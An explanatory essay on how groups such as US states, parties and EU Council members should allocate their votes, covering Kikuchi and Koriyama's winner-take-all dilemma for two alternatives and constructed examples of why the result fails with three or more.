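# How groups should cast their votes when there are three or more alternatives, and why results for two alternatives do not carry over

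## A group deciding how to cast its votes

People take part in many large decisions as members of a group. Americans vote for president by state, members of parliament usually vote with their party, and ministers in the Council of the European Union vote on behalf of their countries. Each group has a number of votes in the larger decision, called its weight, and needs a rule for allocating those votes based on its members' opinions. The rule can decide the result. A state whose voters split almost evenly can give all its votes to the narrow winner or divide them almost evenly, and in a close election the two methods can produce different presidents. The problem belongs partly to social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and partly to game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

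### Two stages

Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022), in *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*, divide a decision made by several groups into two stages. Members first vote on the alternatives. Each group then allocates its weight among the alternatives by its internal rule, and the top-level rule selects the alternative with the most weight. The groups choose their internal rules before anyone knows how their members will vote on a given occasion, so each group has to consider which rule will serve its members best on average. Kikuchi and Koriyama work with two alternatives, but the same two stages describe a choice among three or more.

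The two main rules a group can use to cast its votes are winner-take-all and the proportional rule. Winner-take-all gives all the group's votes to the alternative with the most support among its members. The proportional rule divides the group's votes in proportion to the members' own votes. If a group has ten votes and its members split 60 to 40 between two alternatives, winner-take-all gives all ten to the more popular alternative, while the proportional rule gives it six and the other four. A group can also mix the two rules by giving a fixed share of its votes to the winner and dividing the rest proportionally.

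The clearest example is how American states cast their electoral votes for president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Electoral College* (2026), the least populous states have three votes each and California has 54, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win. The Constitution lets each state's legislature decide how to allocate the state's votes. Forty-eight states and the District of Columbia use winner-take-all. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a candidate who wins California by 50.1 percent to 49.9 and receives all 54 of its votes. Maine and Nebraska give two votes to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district. According to PBS News' *Farewell to the electoral college?* (2026), eighteen states have joined a compact to give their votes to the winner of the national popular vote. Rakich (2026)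 explains in *The Electoral College could be irrelevant as soon as the 2028 election* that the compact could take effect by 2028 if five more states join and it survives in the courts.

A party in a legislature has as many votes as it has seats. If all its representatives vote the party line, and the line follows majority opinion in the party, the party is using the winner-take-all rule. If they vote freely and split in the same proportions as the party's members, the result is the same as under the proportional rule. Party groups in most European parliaments normally vote together, but van Vonno (2016), in *Achieving Party Unity*, found that leaders seldom need discipline to achieve this, because representatives take cues or already agree. A united vote is therefore weak evidence that a party has imposed any rule on its representatives.

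In the Council of the European Union, a government casts its country's vote as a block. Kikuchi and Koriyama count this as winner-take-all if the minister represents the majority at home. The Council's rule for combining these votes is stricter than "most weight wins". According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, most proposals pass when at least 55 percent of member states (15 of the 27) vote in favour and those states hold at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, and an abstention has the effect of a vote against.

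The American top-level rule also has a complication that matters only with three or more candidates. If nobody wins 270 electoral votes, the House of Representatives chooses among the three candidates with the most electoral votes, and each state's delegation has one vote. Each delegation then faces the same problem of how to cast its state's vote, but it cannot divide that vote among the candidates.

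### Sincere votes, strategic votes and two kinds of dominance

Before a group can choose a rule, it has to know what its members' votes mean. A sincere vote is a vote for the voter's favorite alternative, or a truthful ranking if the ballot asks for one. A strategic vote departs from the voter's true preference to get a better result. For example, someone who likes *a* best but expects a close race between *b* and *c* may vote for *b* to keep *c* out. A vote is pivotal if it changes the outcome, given what everyone else does.

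With two alternatives and majority rule, nobody has a reason to vote strategically. Martin Osborne (2025) proves this in *Models in Political Economy* by listing every situation a voter could be in. Suppose the voter prefers *a* to *b*, a coin toss settles ties, and voting takes no time, effort or money. The effect of the vote then depends only on how far *a* leads or trails among the other voters.

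| The voter's action | *a* leads by two or more | *a* leads by one | Level | *a* trails by one | *a* trails by two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for *a* | *a* wins | *a* wins | *a* wins | Tie | *b* wins |
| Vote for *b* | *a* wins | Tie | *b* wins | *b* wins | *b* wins |
| Abstain | *a* wins | *a* wins | Tie | *b* wins | *b* wins |

Voting for *a* does at least as well as the other two actions in every column. It does better than voting for *b* when the other votes are tied or one vote apart, and better than abstaining when they are tied or *a* trails by one. Game theorists call such an action a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other action whatever the other voters do, and sometimes better. If voting takes time or effort, abstaining can be the better choice for someone whose vote is unlikely to change the result, but voting for *b* never is.

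The argument is based on comparing each voter's options one by one, not on whether the voters are in equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only his or her own action. Equilibrium alone would be too weak a test because, as Osborne points out, three or more people who all vote for the same alternative are in equilibrium even if they all dislike it. No single change of vote alters the result. Looking for dominant strategies rules out such cases.

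The same reasoning applies to a member of a group in a two-stage decision. It requires only that an extra vote for *a* never reduces the weight the group gives to *a*, and that extra weight for *a* never makes *a* lose. Winner-take-all and the proportional rule both meet the first requirement, and majority rule among the groups meets the second. So with two alternatives, a group using either rule can assume that its members vote for the alternative they prefer.

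With three alternatives, a group has to guess how others will vote before it can choose its own best vote. Osborne shows that when each voter names one alternative and the one with the most votes wins, a voter can safely rule out only a vote for the alternative he or she likes least. A voter who ranks *a* first, *b* second and *c* last does best to vote for *b* if *b* and *c* are level among the other voters and *a* is far behind, but for *a* if *a* and *c* are level and *b* is far behind.

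When every participant plays a dominant strategy, the outcome can still be Pareto dominated, which means that some other outcome is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. For example, two rival shops may each gain by advertising whatever the other does, so advertising is a dominant strategy for both, yet both would be richer if neither advertised. The same can happen when groups choose their internal rules.

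### Majority rule for two alternatives

There is a strong case for majority rule for finding out which of two alternatives a group prefers. The mathematician Kenneth O. May proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must be decisive, meaning that every combination of opinions yields exactly one result: a win for *x*, a win for *y* or a tie. It must be egalitarian (later writers call this anonymity), so that the result stays the same if two voters exchange opinions. It must be neutral between the alternatives, so that reversing every voter's preference reverses the result. And it must be positively responsive, so that if *x* is winning or tied and one voter moves towards *x*, then *x* wins.

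Hansen (2009) sets out the proof in a few lines in *Kenneth O. May*. It starts with voters evenly split between *x* and *y*. If every voter reverses their preference, neutrality requires the result to reverse too. But each side still has the same number of voters, so equal treatment of voters requires the result to stay the same. Only a tie satisfies both requirements. If *x* then gains one more supporter, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win for *x*, and further supporters cannot undo it. The same argument applies to *y*.

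Hansen also gives rules that each break one condition and keep the others. Counting one person's vote twice breaks equality among voters. Requiring two thirds for *x* but only one third for *y* breaks neutrality, and declaring a tie unless everybody agrees breaks positive responsiveness. Real institutions give up some of these conditions on purpose. For example, the EU Council's thresholds favour the status quo over any proposal, so they are not neutral.

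When there are two alternatives, May's theorem identifies the one a group prefers. It does not determine how much of the group's weight that alternative should get, because the preferred alternative is the same whether the majority is narrow or the group is unanimous. The internal rule must also specify that share.

### Three or more alternatives

May thought that a choice among more than two alternatives could be reduced to choices between two, because one could build the group's choice from its preferences between each pair. The economist Kenneth Arrow replied, in a passage that Hansen reproduces, that this works only if the pairwise preferences are transitive, meaning that a group that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. Arrow added that with more than two alternatives many methods satisfy May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up ranks.

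Plurality rule selects the alternative that most voters rank first. The Borda rule, named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda, uses each voter's whole ranking. Each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it, and the highest total wins. A Condorcet winner, named after Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet, is an alternative that beats each other alternative in a majority vote between the two. With two alternatives the three methods always agree, but Osborne constructs a case with seven voters and four alternatives in which each method picks a different alternative.

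| Rank | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Voter 6 | Voter 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | *a* | *a* | *a* | *c* | *c* | *b* | *d* |
| Second | *c* | *b* | *b* | *b* | *b* | *d* | *c* |
| Third | *b* | *c* | *d* | *d* | *d* | *c* | *b* |
| Last | *d* | *d* | *c* | *a* | *a* | *a* | *a* |

Plurality selects *a*, with three first places against two for *c* and one each for *b* and *d*. *b* wins the Borda count with 13 points, ahead of *c* with 12, *a* with 9 and *d* with 8. The Condorcet winner is *c*, which beats each of the others by four votes to three.

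For a group with these seven members, the rule "give the whole weight to the alternative with most support" no longer fully specifies how to vote. If the group counts first choices, as the American states do, its entire weight goes to *a*, which four of the seven members rank last. The proportional rule does not pick a single winner, but when it uses first choices it also ignores lower rankings. It would give *a* three sevenths of the weight and *b* one seventh, although five of the seven members either rank *b* or *c* first or rank *b* second.

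A Condorcet winner may also fail to exist. The smallest example needs three voters and three alternatives.

| Rank | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| Second | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| Last | *c* | *b* | *a* |

Voters 1 and 2 prefer *a* to *b*, voters 1 and 3 prefer *b* to *c*, and voters 2 and 3 prefer *c* to *a*. Each alternative loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. This majority cycle is the failure of transitivity that Arrow had in mind. Plurality and Borda both produce a three-way tie, since each alternative has one first place and three points.

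Osborne cites calculations by William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn showing that at least 91 percent of the possible combinations of strict rankings of three alternatives have a Condorcet winner, however many voters there are. With eight alternatives, the figure falls to about 58 percent. These percentages give every combination equal weight, but actual opinions are seldom so evenly spread. There is always a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favourite point on a line and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it.

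Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that with two alternatives, winner-take-all is a dominant strategy for every group that chooses its own rule. Their proof relies on each alternative having only one rival, and on votes that show which of the two each member prefers. Which internal rule should a group adopt when there are three or more alternatives, and is winner-take-all still a dominant strategy?

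## Solving the case of two alternatives

With two alternatives, a group's rule only has to specify how much of the group's weight goes to the majority's choice for each size of majority. Kikuchi and Koriyama treat this as a game in which all groups choose their rules at the same time. Winner-take-all is a dominant strategy for each group, but another set of rules would make every group better off, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

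### The model

Kikuchi and Koriyama label the alternatives +1 and −1. The vote margin θᵢ in group *i* is the share of members who prefer +1 minus the share who prefer −1. It runs from −1, when all members prefer −1, to 1, when all prefer +1. A 60–40 split in favour of +1 gives a margin of 0.2.

The internal rule φᵢ turns this vote margin into a weight margin, which is the share of the group's weight that goes to +1 minus the share that goes to −1. A group with 50 votes and a weight margin of 0.2 gives 30 votes to +1 and 20 to −1. Under winner-take-all, φᵢ(θᵢ) is 1 when θᵢ is positive and −1 when it is negative. Under the proportional rule, φᵢ(θᵢ) = θᵢ. A group may choose any other rule, including one that produces fractions of a vote, as long as more support for an alternative never reduces the weight it receives.

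If group *i* has weight wᵢ, it adds wᵢφᵢ(θᵢ) to the lead of +1 over −1. The decision *d* is the sign of the total lead:

d = sign of ( w₁φ₁(θ₁) + w₂φ₂(θ₂) + … + wₙφₙ(θₙ) )

A positive total means that +1 wins and a negative total that −1 wins. A coin toss settles a total of zero.

Each member gets a payoff of 1 if the alternative he or she prefers wins, and −1 otherwise. In a group that splits 60 to 40 for +1, the average payoff is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if +1 wins and −0.2 if −1 wins. In general it is θᵢ × d. Since the groups choose their rules before anyone knows the margins, group *i* tries to maximise the expected value

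Uᵢ = E(θᵢ × d)

A payoff of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen member gets their preferred alternative with probability (1 + 0.25)/2, or 62.5 percent. The same formula works if some members care more than others, but θᵢ is then the group's benefit from +1 minus its benefit from −1.

The model assumes that every member votes, and votes sincerely. Sincere voting is safe to assume with two alternatives, but full turnout is a simplification. In the experiment *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic* (2024), which also has two candidates and several groups, each voter learns a personal cost of voting and may abstain, so the margin among those who vote can differ from the margin among all members.

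Kikuchi and Koriyama's main theorem requires only one assumption about opinions, that the margins have a joint probability density covering every possible combination. Exact ties therefore have probability zero. The assumption allows groups to lean heavily towards one alternative, as Democratic and Republican states do, and allows opinions in different groups to be correlated.

### Why winner-take-all is a dominant strategy

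Take a group whose majority prefers +1, so that θᵢ is positive. Let *x* be the weight margin it chooses, and let *S* be the lead that all the other groups together give to +1. The group's expected payoff, given its own margin, is

θᵢ × ( probability that wᵢx + S > 0, minus probability that wᵢx + S < 0 )

Raising *x* increases the lead of +1 for every value of *S*. This can turn a defeat into a win but never a win into a defeat, so it cannot reduce the group's expected payoff. The group therefore does best with *x* = 1, the largest possible value, which gives +1 its whole weight. If the majority prefers −1, the same reasoning leads to *x* = −1. The best rule is therefore winner-take-all, which picks 1 for every positive margin and −1 for every negative one.

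The argument works whatever rules the other groups use, and even if the groups' opinions are correlated. Correlation may make some values of *S* more likely when θᵢ is high, but the group's choice of *x* has no effect on *S*.

A dominant strategy must also do strictly better in at least one situation. If the other groups all use the proportional rule, their combined lead can take any value between minus and plus their total weight. If group *i* has no more than half of all the votes, any increase in *x* then turns some possible defeats into wins, so any departure from winner-take-all makes the group worse off on average.

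A group with more than half the votes can win without casting all of them for its majority's choice. If it has 60 votes out of 100, it wins whenever it gives that choice more than 50, so winner-take-all does no better than a rule that always gives the choice at least 51. Winner-take-all is still never worse for such a group than any other rule. But it is a dominant strategy in the strict sense for every group only if no group has more than half the votes.

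### Why every group could do better

Three groups, A, B and C, have ten votes each. A and B both split 60 to 40 in favour of +1, while C is unanimous for −1. If all three use the proportional rule, A and B each give +1 a lead of two votes, C gives −1 a lead of ten, and −1 wins. If A alone switches to winner-take-all, it gives +1 a lead of ten, and +1 wins by two votes. The average member's payoff rises from −0.2 to 0.2 in both A and B, but falls from 1 to −1 in C.

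A has good reason to switch, since its majority then gets what it wants. But on another occasion A may be the unanimous group that two narrow majorities outvote. If each group is in C's position a third of the time, its average payoff in this situation is 0.2 if −1 wins and −0.2 if +1 wins. The groups lose because winner-take-all gives a narrowly divided group as much influence as a unanimous one.

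To turn this into a general proof, Kikuchi and Koriyama first work out which outcomes are efficient, meaning that no other outcome Pareto dominates them. They attach a number qᵢ to each group, zero or greater, with at least one above zero, and look for the decision that maximises q₁U₁ + … + qₙUₙ. Because Uᵢ is the expected value of θᵢ × d, this total equals

E( d × (q₁θ₁ + q₂θ₂ + … + qₙθₙ) )

For any given margins, *d* is either 1 or −1, so the product is largest when *d* has the same sign as the weighted sum of margins. The sum is zero with probability zero, so any decision method that differs from this one with positive probability gives a smaller total.

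Deciding by the sign of such a sum is therefore efficient. If another method were at least as good for every group, its total would be at least as large, which is impossible unless the two methods almost always agree.

The converse also relies on the payoffs that groups can achieve. If groups may also choose between sets of rules by lottery, these payoffs form a convex set, which is a set that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. By a standard result, every efficient point of a convex set maximises some weighted sum of the payoffs, with weights of zero or more. So every efficient outcome follows the sign of a weighted sum of margins.

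Groups can produce these outcomes by choosing rules of the form φᵢ(θᵢ) = λᵢθᵢ, where each λᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and at least one is above zero. Kikuchi and Koriyama call a set of rules, one for each group, a profile, and a set of this form a generalized proportional profile. A group with λᵢ = 0.5, for example, divides half its weight in proportion to its members' votes and splits the other half evenly between the alternatives. The efficient profiles therefore include the ordinary proportional profile, in which λᵢ is 1 for every group, and the profile in which λᵢ is proportional to each group's population divided by its weight, which gives the same result as a direct popular vote.

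If every group uses winner-take-all, the outcome cannot be efficient unless one group has more than half the weight. Suppose it were efficient without such a group. The decision would then always follow the sign of some weighted sum of the groups' margins. Since no group can dictate the result, at least two groups must have positive weights in that sum. Call two of them 1 and 2, and suppose every other group is so evenly divided that its margin hardly affects the sum.

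- If group 1 is almost unanimous for +1 and group 2 leans very slightly towards −1, the sum is positive and +1 must win.
- If group 1 leans very slightly towards +1 and group 2 is almost unanimous for −1, the sum is negative and −1 must win.

But each group's majority is the same in both situations, so winner-take-all must produce the same decision in both. This contradiction shows that some other profile Pareto dominates winner-take-all. If one group does have more than half the weight, winner-take-all is efficient, because the decision always matches that group's majority and any real change would make the group worse off.

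An agreement to use better rules would need enforcement, since each group could still gain by going back to winner-take-all. Kikuchi and Koriyama see the interstate compact for the national popular vote as a way to solve this problem. The compact takes effect only when its members have a majority of the electoral votes, so a state that joins early does not have to give up winner-take-all alone.

### Florida, New York and Wyoming

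The theorem proves that a better profile exists, but the obvious candidates may not be better. Kikuchi and Koriyama illustrate this with a country of three states, using each state's 2020 electoral votes and estimated 2018 voting-age population. They assume that the states' margins are independent and that every margin from −1 to 1 is equally likely.

| | Electoral votes | Voting-age population | Winner-take-all | Proportional | Popular vote | Equal weight for each state's margin |
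|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 29 | 15,047,000 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.343 | 0.271 |
| New York | 29 | 13,684,000 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.271 |
| Wyoming | 3 | 422,000 | 0.250 | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.271 |
| Average per person | | | 0.250 | 0.328 | 0.329 | 0.271 |

Under winner-take-all, any two states outvote the third, so Wyoming's three votes are as useful as Florida's 29. Each state's majority loses only when both other states oppose it, which happens a quarter of the time. It wins the other three quarters, so its wins exceed its losses by half of all decisions. The average size of a margin is also one half, so each state's payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

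Under the proportional rule, Wyoming's votes matter only when Florida and New York almost cancel each other out. Its payoff falls to 0.034, so a Wyoming voter is on the winning side only about 52 percent of the time. The two large states gain but Wyoming loses, so the proportional profile does not Pareto dominate winner-take-all. The popular vote is even worse for Wyoming, because it has more electoral votes per person than the other two states.

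The profile in the last column sets λᵢ = 1/wᵢ, so the decision follows the unweighted sum of the three margins. Florida and New York could produce the same result by each dividing three of their votes in proportion to the popular vote and splitting the other 26 evenly, while Wyoming divided all three of its votes proportionally. Wyoming would keep the equal influence it has under winner-take-all, and the size of each majority would now affect the decision. All three states gain, although a voter's chance of being on the winning side rises only from 62.5 percent to about 63.5 percent.

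This profile raises the average payoff per person by about a quarter as much as the popular vote would. The rest of the gain would come at Wyoming's expense. A change that every state would accept can therefore be much smaller than the one that would most benefit the population as a whole.

### Many groups

With enough groups, the proportional profile Pareto dominates winner-take-all, but only under stronger assumptions. Kikuchi and Koriyama assume that the groups' margins are independent and come from the same distribution, which is symmetric between the alternatives. They also assume that the weights stay within fixed limits and that, as the number of groups grows, the distribution of weights converges to a fixed distribution over a range of values. Finally, every group is assumed to use the same rule φ, which treats the two alternatives alike.

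When the number of groups *n* is large, the payoff of group *i* is then approximately

Uᵢ ≈ ( 2wᵢ / √(2πn) ) × √( E(θ²) / average of w² ) × Corr( θ, φ(θ) )

Here π is the constant 3.14…, w² is averaged over all groups, and Corr is the correlation between a group's vote margin and its weight margin. The choice of rule affects the payoff only through this correlation. The proportional rule has a correlation of 1, and any rule that produces different outcomes has a lower one. So once there are enough groups, every group does better when all use the proportional rule than when all use any other rule.

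The formula also shows how individually sensible choices add up to a loss. A group changes the result only when the others' combined lead is small enough for its votes to overturn. With many independent groups, this lead follows a bell curve that is nearly flat around zero. The group's chance of overturning it is therefore proportional to the net weight the group gives its majority's choice, divided by the typical size of the lead.

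Suppose again that every margin from −1 to 1 is equally likely. A group that switches alone from the proportional rule to winner-take-all hardly affects the overall lead, so its payoff rises by 50 percent, as the average of θ × φ(θ) rises from one third to one half. If every group switches, the typical size of the lead grows by 73 percent, because groups with narrow majorities now cast all their votes for one side. Each group's payoff is then 1.5/1.73, or about 0.866, of what it was under the proportional rule.

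Mixtures of the two rules fall in between. Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that, with enough groups, every group does worse as all of them allocate a larger share of their weight by winner-take-all. Winner-take-all is still not the worst possible rule, because if every group always split its weight evenly, a coin toss would settle every decision and every payoff would be zero.

#### The congressional district profile

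The formula also implies that a group's payoff is roughly proportional to its weight under any common rule, so large groups do far better than small ones. Kikuchi and Koriyama therefore examine a profile inspired by Maine and Nebraska, in which each group gives a fixed number of votes *c* to its majority's choice and divides the rest proportionally. This is called the congressional district profile, a slightly misleading name because the model divides the remaining votes by statewide vote share instead of giving them to district winners.

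Two votes awarded to the statewide winner make up a larger share of a small state's total than of a large state's. Small states therefore use a rule close to winner-take-all, which is their dominant strategy, while large states use one close to the proportional rule. When there are many groups, each group's payoff is approximately a constant, the same for all groups, plus an amount proportional to its weight. This distributes payoffs more equally than any single rule used by all groups, in the sense that the groups with the lowest payoffs get a larger share of the total, however many of them one counts.

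#### Fifty states and the District of Columbia

To find out whether 51 groups are enough for these results to apply, Kikuchi and Koriyama simulated ten billion elections with the electoral votes of 2020, when California had 55. They again drew independent margins from the uniform distribution. The mixture in their simulation allocates 102 of the 538 electoral votes by winner-take-all, the same proportion in each state. The district profile also allocates 102 this way, but two per state.

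| Electoral votes of the state | Winner-take-all | Mixture | Proportional | District profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0113 | 0.0130 | 0.0133 | 0.0167 |
| 10 | 0.0378 | 0.0436 | 0.0443 | 0.0461 |
| 20 | 0.0762 | 0.0877 | 0.0891 | 0.0885 |
| 38 (Texas) | 0.1494 | 0.1706 | 0.1729 | 0.1677 |
| 55 (California) | 0.2356 | 0.2615 | 0.2614 | 0.2507 |

Every state gains from switching from winner-take-all to the proportional profile, including Wyoming, which lost heavily from the same switch in the three-state example. The ratio of the winner-take-all payoff to the proportional payoff is 0.852 in the smallest states, 0.864 in Texas and 0.901 in California, compared with the predicted 0.866.

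The formula predicts that the payoff under the mixture is 0.989 times the proportional payoff, and the simulated ratios range from 0.982 to 1.000. Kikuchi and Koriyama write that every state prefers the proportional profile to the mixture, but in their figures California does very slightly better under the mixture. The result holds for many groups of limited size, but apparently can fail when a single group has a tenth of all the votes.

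The district profile also Pareto dominates winner-take-all, raising payoffs by 48 percent in the smallest states and by 6 percent in California. Compared with the proportional profile, it gives higher payoffs to the 44 jurisdictions with up to 16 votes and lower payoffs to the seven largest states, so neither profile dominates the other.

The simulation assumes neutral and independent states, but real states have lasting political leanings, and opinion tends to shift in many states at once. These figures are therefore not estimates of what Americans would gain from a reform. Kikuchi and Koriyama defend the assumption by arguing that one should judge a constitution without favouring particular groups for their present opinions. The proof of the dilemma does not depend on the assumption.

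### Earlier findings

The advantage of voting as a bloc was already known. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, considered nine voters who are each equally likely to vote either way. Without blocs, each is pivotal with probability 0.273. If three of them agree to cast all their votes for the side that most of the three prefer, the probability rises to 0.391 for each of them and falls to 0.156 for each of the other six. The six can regain some influence by forming two blocs of three, but then everyone is pivotal with probability 0.250, which is lower than without blocs.

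In Gelman's model, voters decide whether to form groups, whereas in the winner-take-all dilemma the groups already exist. Eguia also studied how blocs form. *Voting blocs, party discipline and party formation* (2011) finds that members' willingness to accept party discipline depends on their preferences, the sizes of the parties and the rules the blocs use. *Endogenous Parties in an Assembly* (2011) proves that in a stylized assembly two small blocs form, one on each side of the ideological divide.

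Other work compared the rules for American states. In *A power measure analysis of Amendment 36 in Colorado*, Beisbart and Bovens (2008) examined a proposal to divide Colorado's electoral votes proportionally. Only 34.78 percent of voters supported it, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado Selection of Presidential Electors Act (2004)*. Beisbart and Bovens concluded that a switch by Colorado alone would be worse than the existing system on every measure they used, both from Colorado's perspective and impartially. According to Kikuchi and Koriyama, Hummel (2011) proved that a majority of voters in a state are worse off if their state alone abandons winner-take-all.

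Beisbart and Bovens found mixed results for a switch by all states to the proportional rule. Colorado did better by a measure that ignores how people actually vote but, with some qualifications, not by one that takes actual voting patterns into account. From an impartial perspective, each measure gave the opposite answer. These measures differ from the payoff in the winner-take-all dilemma, so the results do not contradict the simulation, but they are a reason not to conclude from it that every state would gain from the proportional rule in practice.

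The earlier studies relied on particular examples, particular distributions of opinion or small sets of possible rules. Kikuchi and Koriyama proved that the dilemma arises for any distribution of weights in which no group has more than half the total. Their proof allows opinions to be correlated and one-sided, and lets groups choose from a wide range of rules. They also proved that some profile of rules makes every group better off than winner-take-all does, a stronger result than showing that winner-take-all lowers the average payoff.

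The conflict between efficiency and incentives persists with more alternatives, since *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) proves a version of it for any number. But the proof that winner-take-all is dominant does not carry over in the same way. Kikuchi and Koriyama expect three or more alternatives to require a different analysis, because a group's best rule then depends on how its members vote strategically.

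## What fails when a third alternative is added

The two-alternative proof that winner-take-all is a dominant strategy assumes that extra weight for the favourite never hurts, that one number describes the group's opinion, that the group has a clear majority choice, and that its members vote sincerely. All four can fail once there is a third alternative.

### The steps that need two alternatives

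With two alternatives, any vote a group adds to +1 comes from −1, but with three, a group that adds a vote to *a* has to take it from *b* or *c*, and it matters which. Suppose the top-level rule is plurality, so that the alternative with the most weight wins, and that the group's members on average like *a* best, *b* second and *c* least.

| The group moves a vote | Possible changes of winner | Effect on the group |
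|---|---|---|
| From *c* to *a* | *c* to *a*, *c* to *b*, *b* to *a* | Always a gain |
| From *b* to *a* | *c* to *a*, *b* to *a* | A gain |
| From *b* to *a* | *b* to *c* | A loss |

With three alternatives, a group still never does worse by moving votes from its least preferred alternative, *c*, to its favourite, *a*. But the argument for two alternatives no longer determines how the group should divide its votes between *a* and its second choice, *b*, because moving a vote from *b* to *a* can make *c* win.

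The same gap appears when voters score the alternatives instead of dividing a fixed number of votes. A lemma in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* implies that voters have an incentive to give extreme scores to their best and worst alternatives. This determines the whole ballot when there are two alternatives, but with three the voter still has to choose a score for the middle one.

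The vote margin θᵢ also no longer adequately summarizes opinion. Two alternatives allow only two strict rankings, so the share of members who hold one determines the share who hold the other. Three alternatives allow six rankings and four allow 24, so a full description takes five numbers for three alternatives and 23 for four. The payoff formula θᵢ × d fails too, because it assumes that whatever the group gains from one result it loses from the other. With three alternatives there are three average payoffs, and the group needs to know how close its second choice comes to its first, which rankings do not show.

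Winner-take-all also requires a winner within the group. With two alternatives, there is always one unless the vote is tied. With three, the alternative with the most first choices may have well under half of them, reasonable voting methods can pick different winners, and majority preferences can form a cycle.

The alternative with the most first choices can give members the lowest average payoff. Suppose that 40 percent of a group rank the alternatives *a*, *b*, *c*, 35 percent rank them *c*, *b*, *a*, and 25 percent rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Each member gets 1 if their first choice wins, 0.6 for their second and 0 for their third. Then *a* has the most first choices, but its average payoff is 0.40, compared with 0.50 for *c* and 0.70 for *b*. A group that counted first choices and used winner-take-all would still give its whole weight to *a*. This cannot happen with two alternatives if all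 members care equally, because the majority's choice then always has the higher average payoff.

The last assumption is sincere voting, which Kikuchi and Koriyama justify by requiring that more support for an alternative never reduces the weight the group gives it. With three alternatives, members may still have a reason to vote strategically under a rule that meets this requirement. When a member votes for *a* instead of *b*, the weight of *a* does not fall, but the weight of *b* may, which can let *c* win. Each member faces the same problem as the group, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that this problem is not limited to plurality.

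Strategic voting makes it harder for the group to compare internal rules. If members vote sincerely, the group can apply each rule to the same set of votes and compare the results. Strategic members may vote differently under different rules, so the group has to predict both the votes and the result under each rule.

In the concluding remarks of their working paper, Kikuchi and Koriyama give this as the main reason why three or more alternatives need a different analysis. They argue that further progress requires additional assumptions, for example about how individuals vote or how the alternatives are related. They cite a successful example by Sascha Kurz, Nicola Maaser and Stefan Napel, who place the alternatives on a line. Kikuchi and Koriyama leave a full analysis to future research.

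They also defend the two-alternative model as a description of yes-or-no votes in a legislature, where the choice is between a proposal and the status quo. But they acknowledge that the model leaves out the political process that produced the proposal. For example, a parliament may vote yes or no on a budget after its parties have considered a dozen.

### A group with no dominant allocation

Winner-take-all can stop being a dominant strategy even if every member votes sincerely, as the following constructed example illustrates.

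Three groups have weights of 6, 8 and 10, so none has more than half of the total of 24. The top-level rule is plurality. In group 1, 60 percent of members rank the alternatives *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 percent rank them *b*, *a*, *c*. A member gets 1 from their first choice, 0.6 from their second and 0 from their third. The average payoff in group 1 is therefore

- 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 if *a* wins
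- 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76 if *b* wins
- 0 if *c* wins.

Group 1 has a clear majority for *a*, which is also the best alternative for its members on average. Its difficulty comes entirely from the other two groups. Group 3 always gives its 10 votes to *c*. Group 2 gives all 8 of its votes to *b* in case 1, but gives 5 to *a* and 3 to *b* in case 2.

| Group 1's rule | Group 1's votes | Totals in case 1 | Winner in case 1 | Totals in case 2 | Winner in case 2 |
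|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | *a* 6 | *a* 6, *b* 8, *c* 10 | *c* | *a* 11, *b* 3, *c* 10 | *a* |
| Proportional | *a* 3.6, *b* 2.4 | *a* 3.6, *b* 10.4, *c* 10 | *b* | *a* 8.6, *b* 5.4, *c* 10 | *c* |

Under winner-take-all, group 1 gets its favourite in case 2 but its worst alternative in case 1, where it casts all six votes for an alternative that cannot win. Under the proportional rule, *b* wins in case 1, but *a* gets too few votes to win in case 2.

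No other way of dividing the six votes is best in both cases. In case 1, *a* has no votes from the other groups and cannot reach *c*'s 10, so the best possible result for group 1 is a win for *b*. Since *b* starts with 8 votes, it needs more than 2 from group 1 to beat *c*. In case 2, the best possible result is a win for *a*, which starts with 5 votes and needs more than 5 from group 1. An allocation that is best in both cases would need more than 7 votes, and group 1 has only 6. Group 1 therefore has no dominant allocation, so winner-take-all cannot be a dominant strategy.

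Group 1 could use ranked ballots to learn that everyone prefers both *a* and *b* to *c*, but this would not help because it would still have only six votes. The problem would also remain if the members agreed with each other. If every member ranked the alternatives *a*, *b*, *c*, the best obtainable result would still be *b* in case 1 and *a* in case 2.

#### Choosing under uncertainty

Suppose group 1 thinks that case 1 has probability *p* and case 2 has probability 1 − *p*. The proportional rule gives it 0.76 in case 1 and nothing in case 2, while winner-take-all gives it nothing in case 1 and 0.84 in case 2. The expected payoffs are

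Proportional rule: 0.76p

Winner-take-all: 0.84(1 − p)

The proportional rule is better when 0.76p > 0.84(1 − p), which means p > 0.84/1.60 = 0.525. No other allocation beats the better of the two, because none can elect both *b* in case 1 and *a* in case 2.

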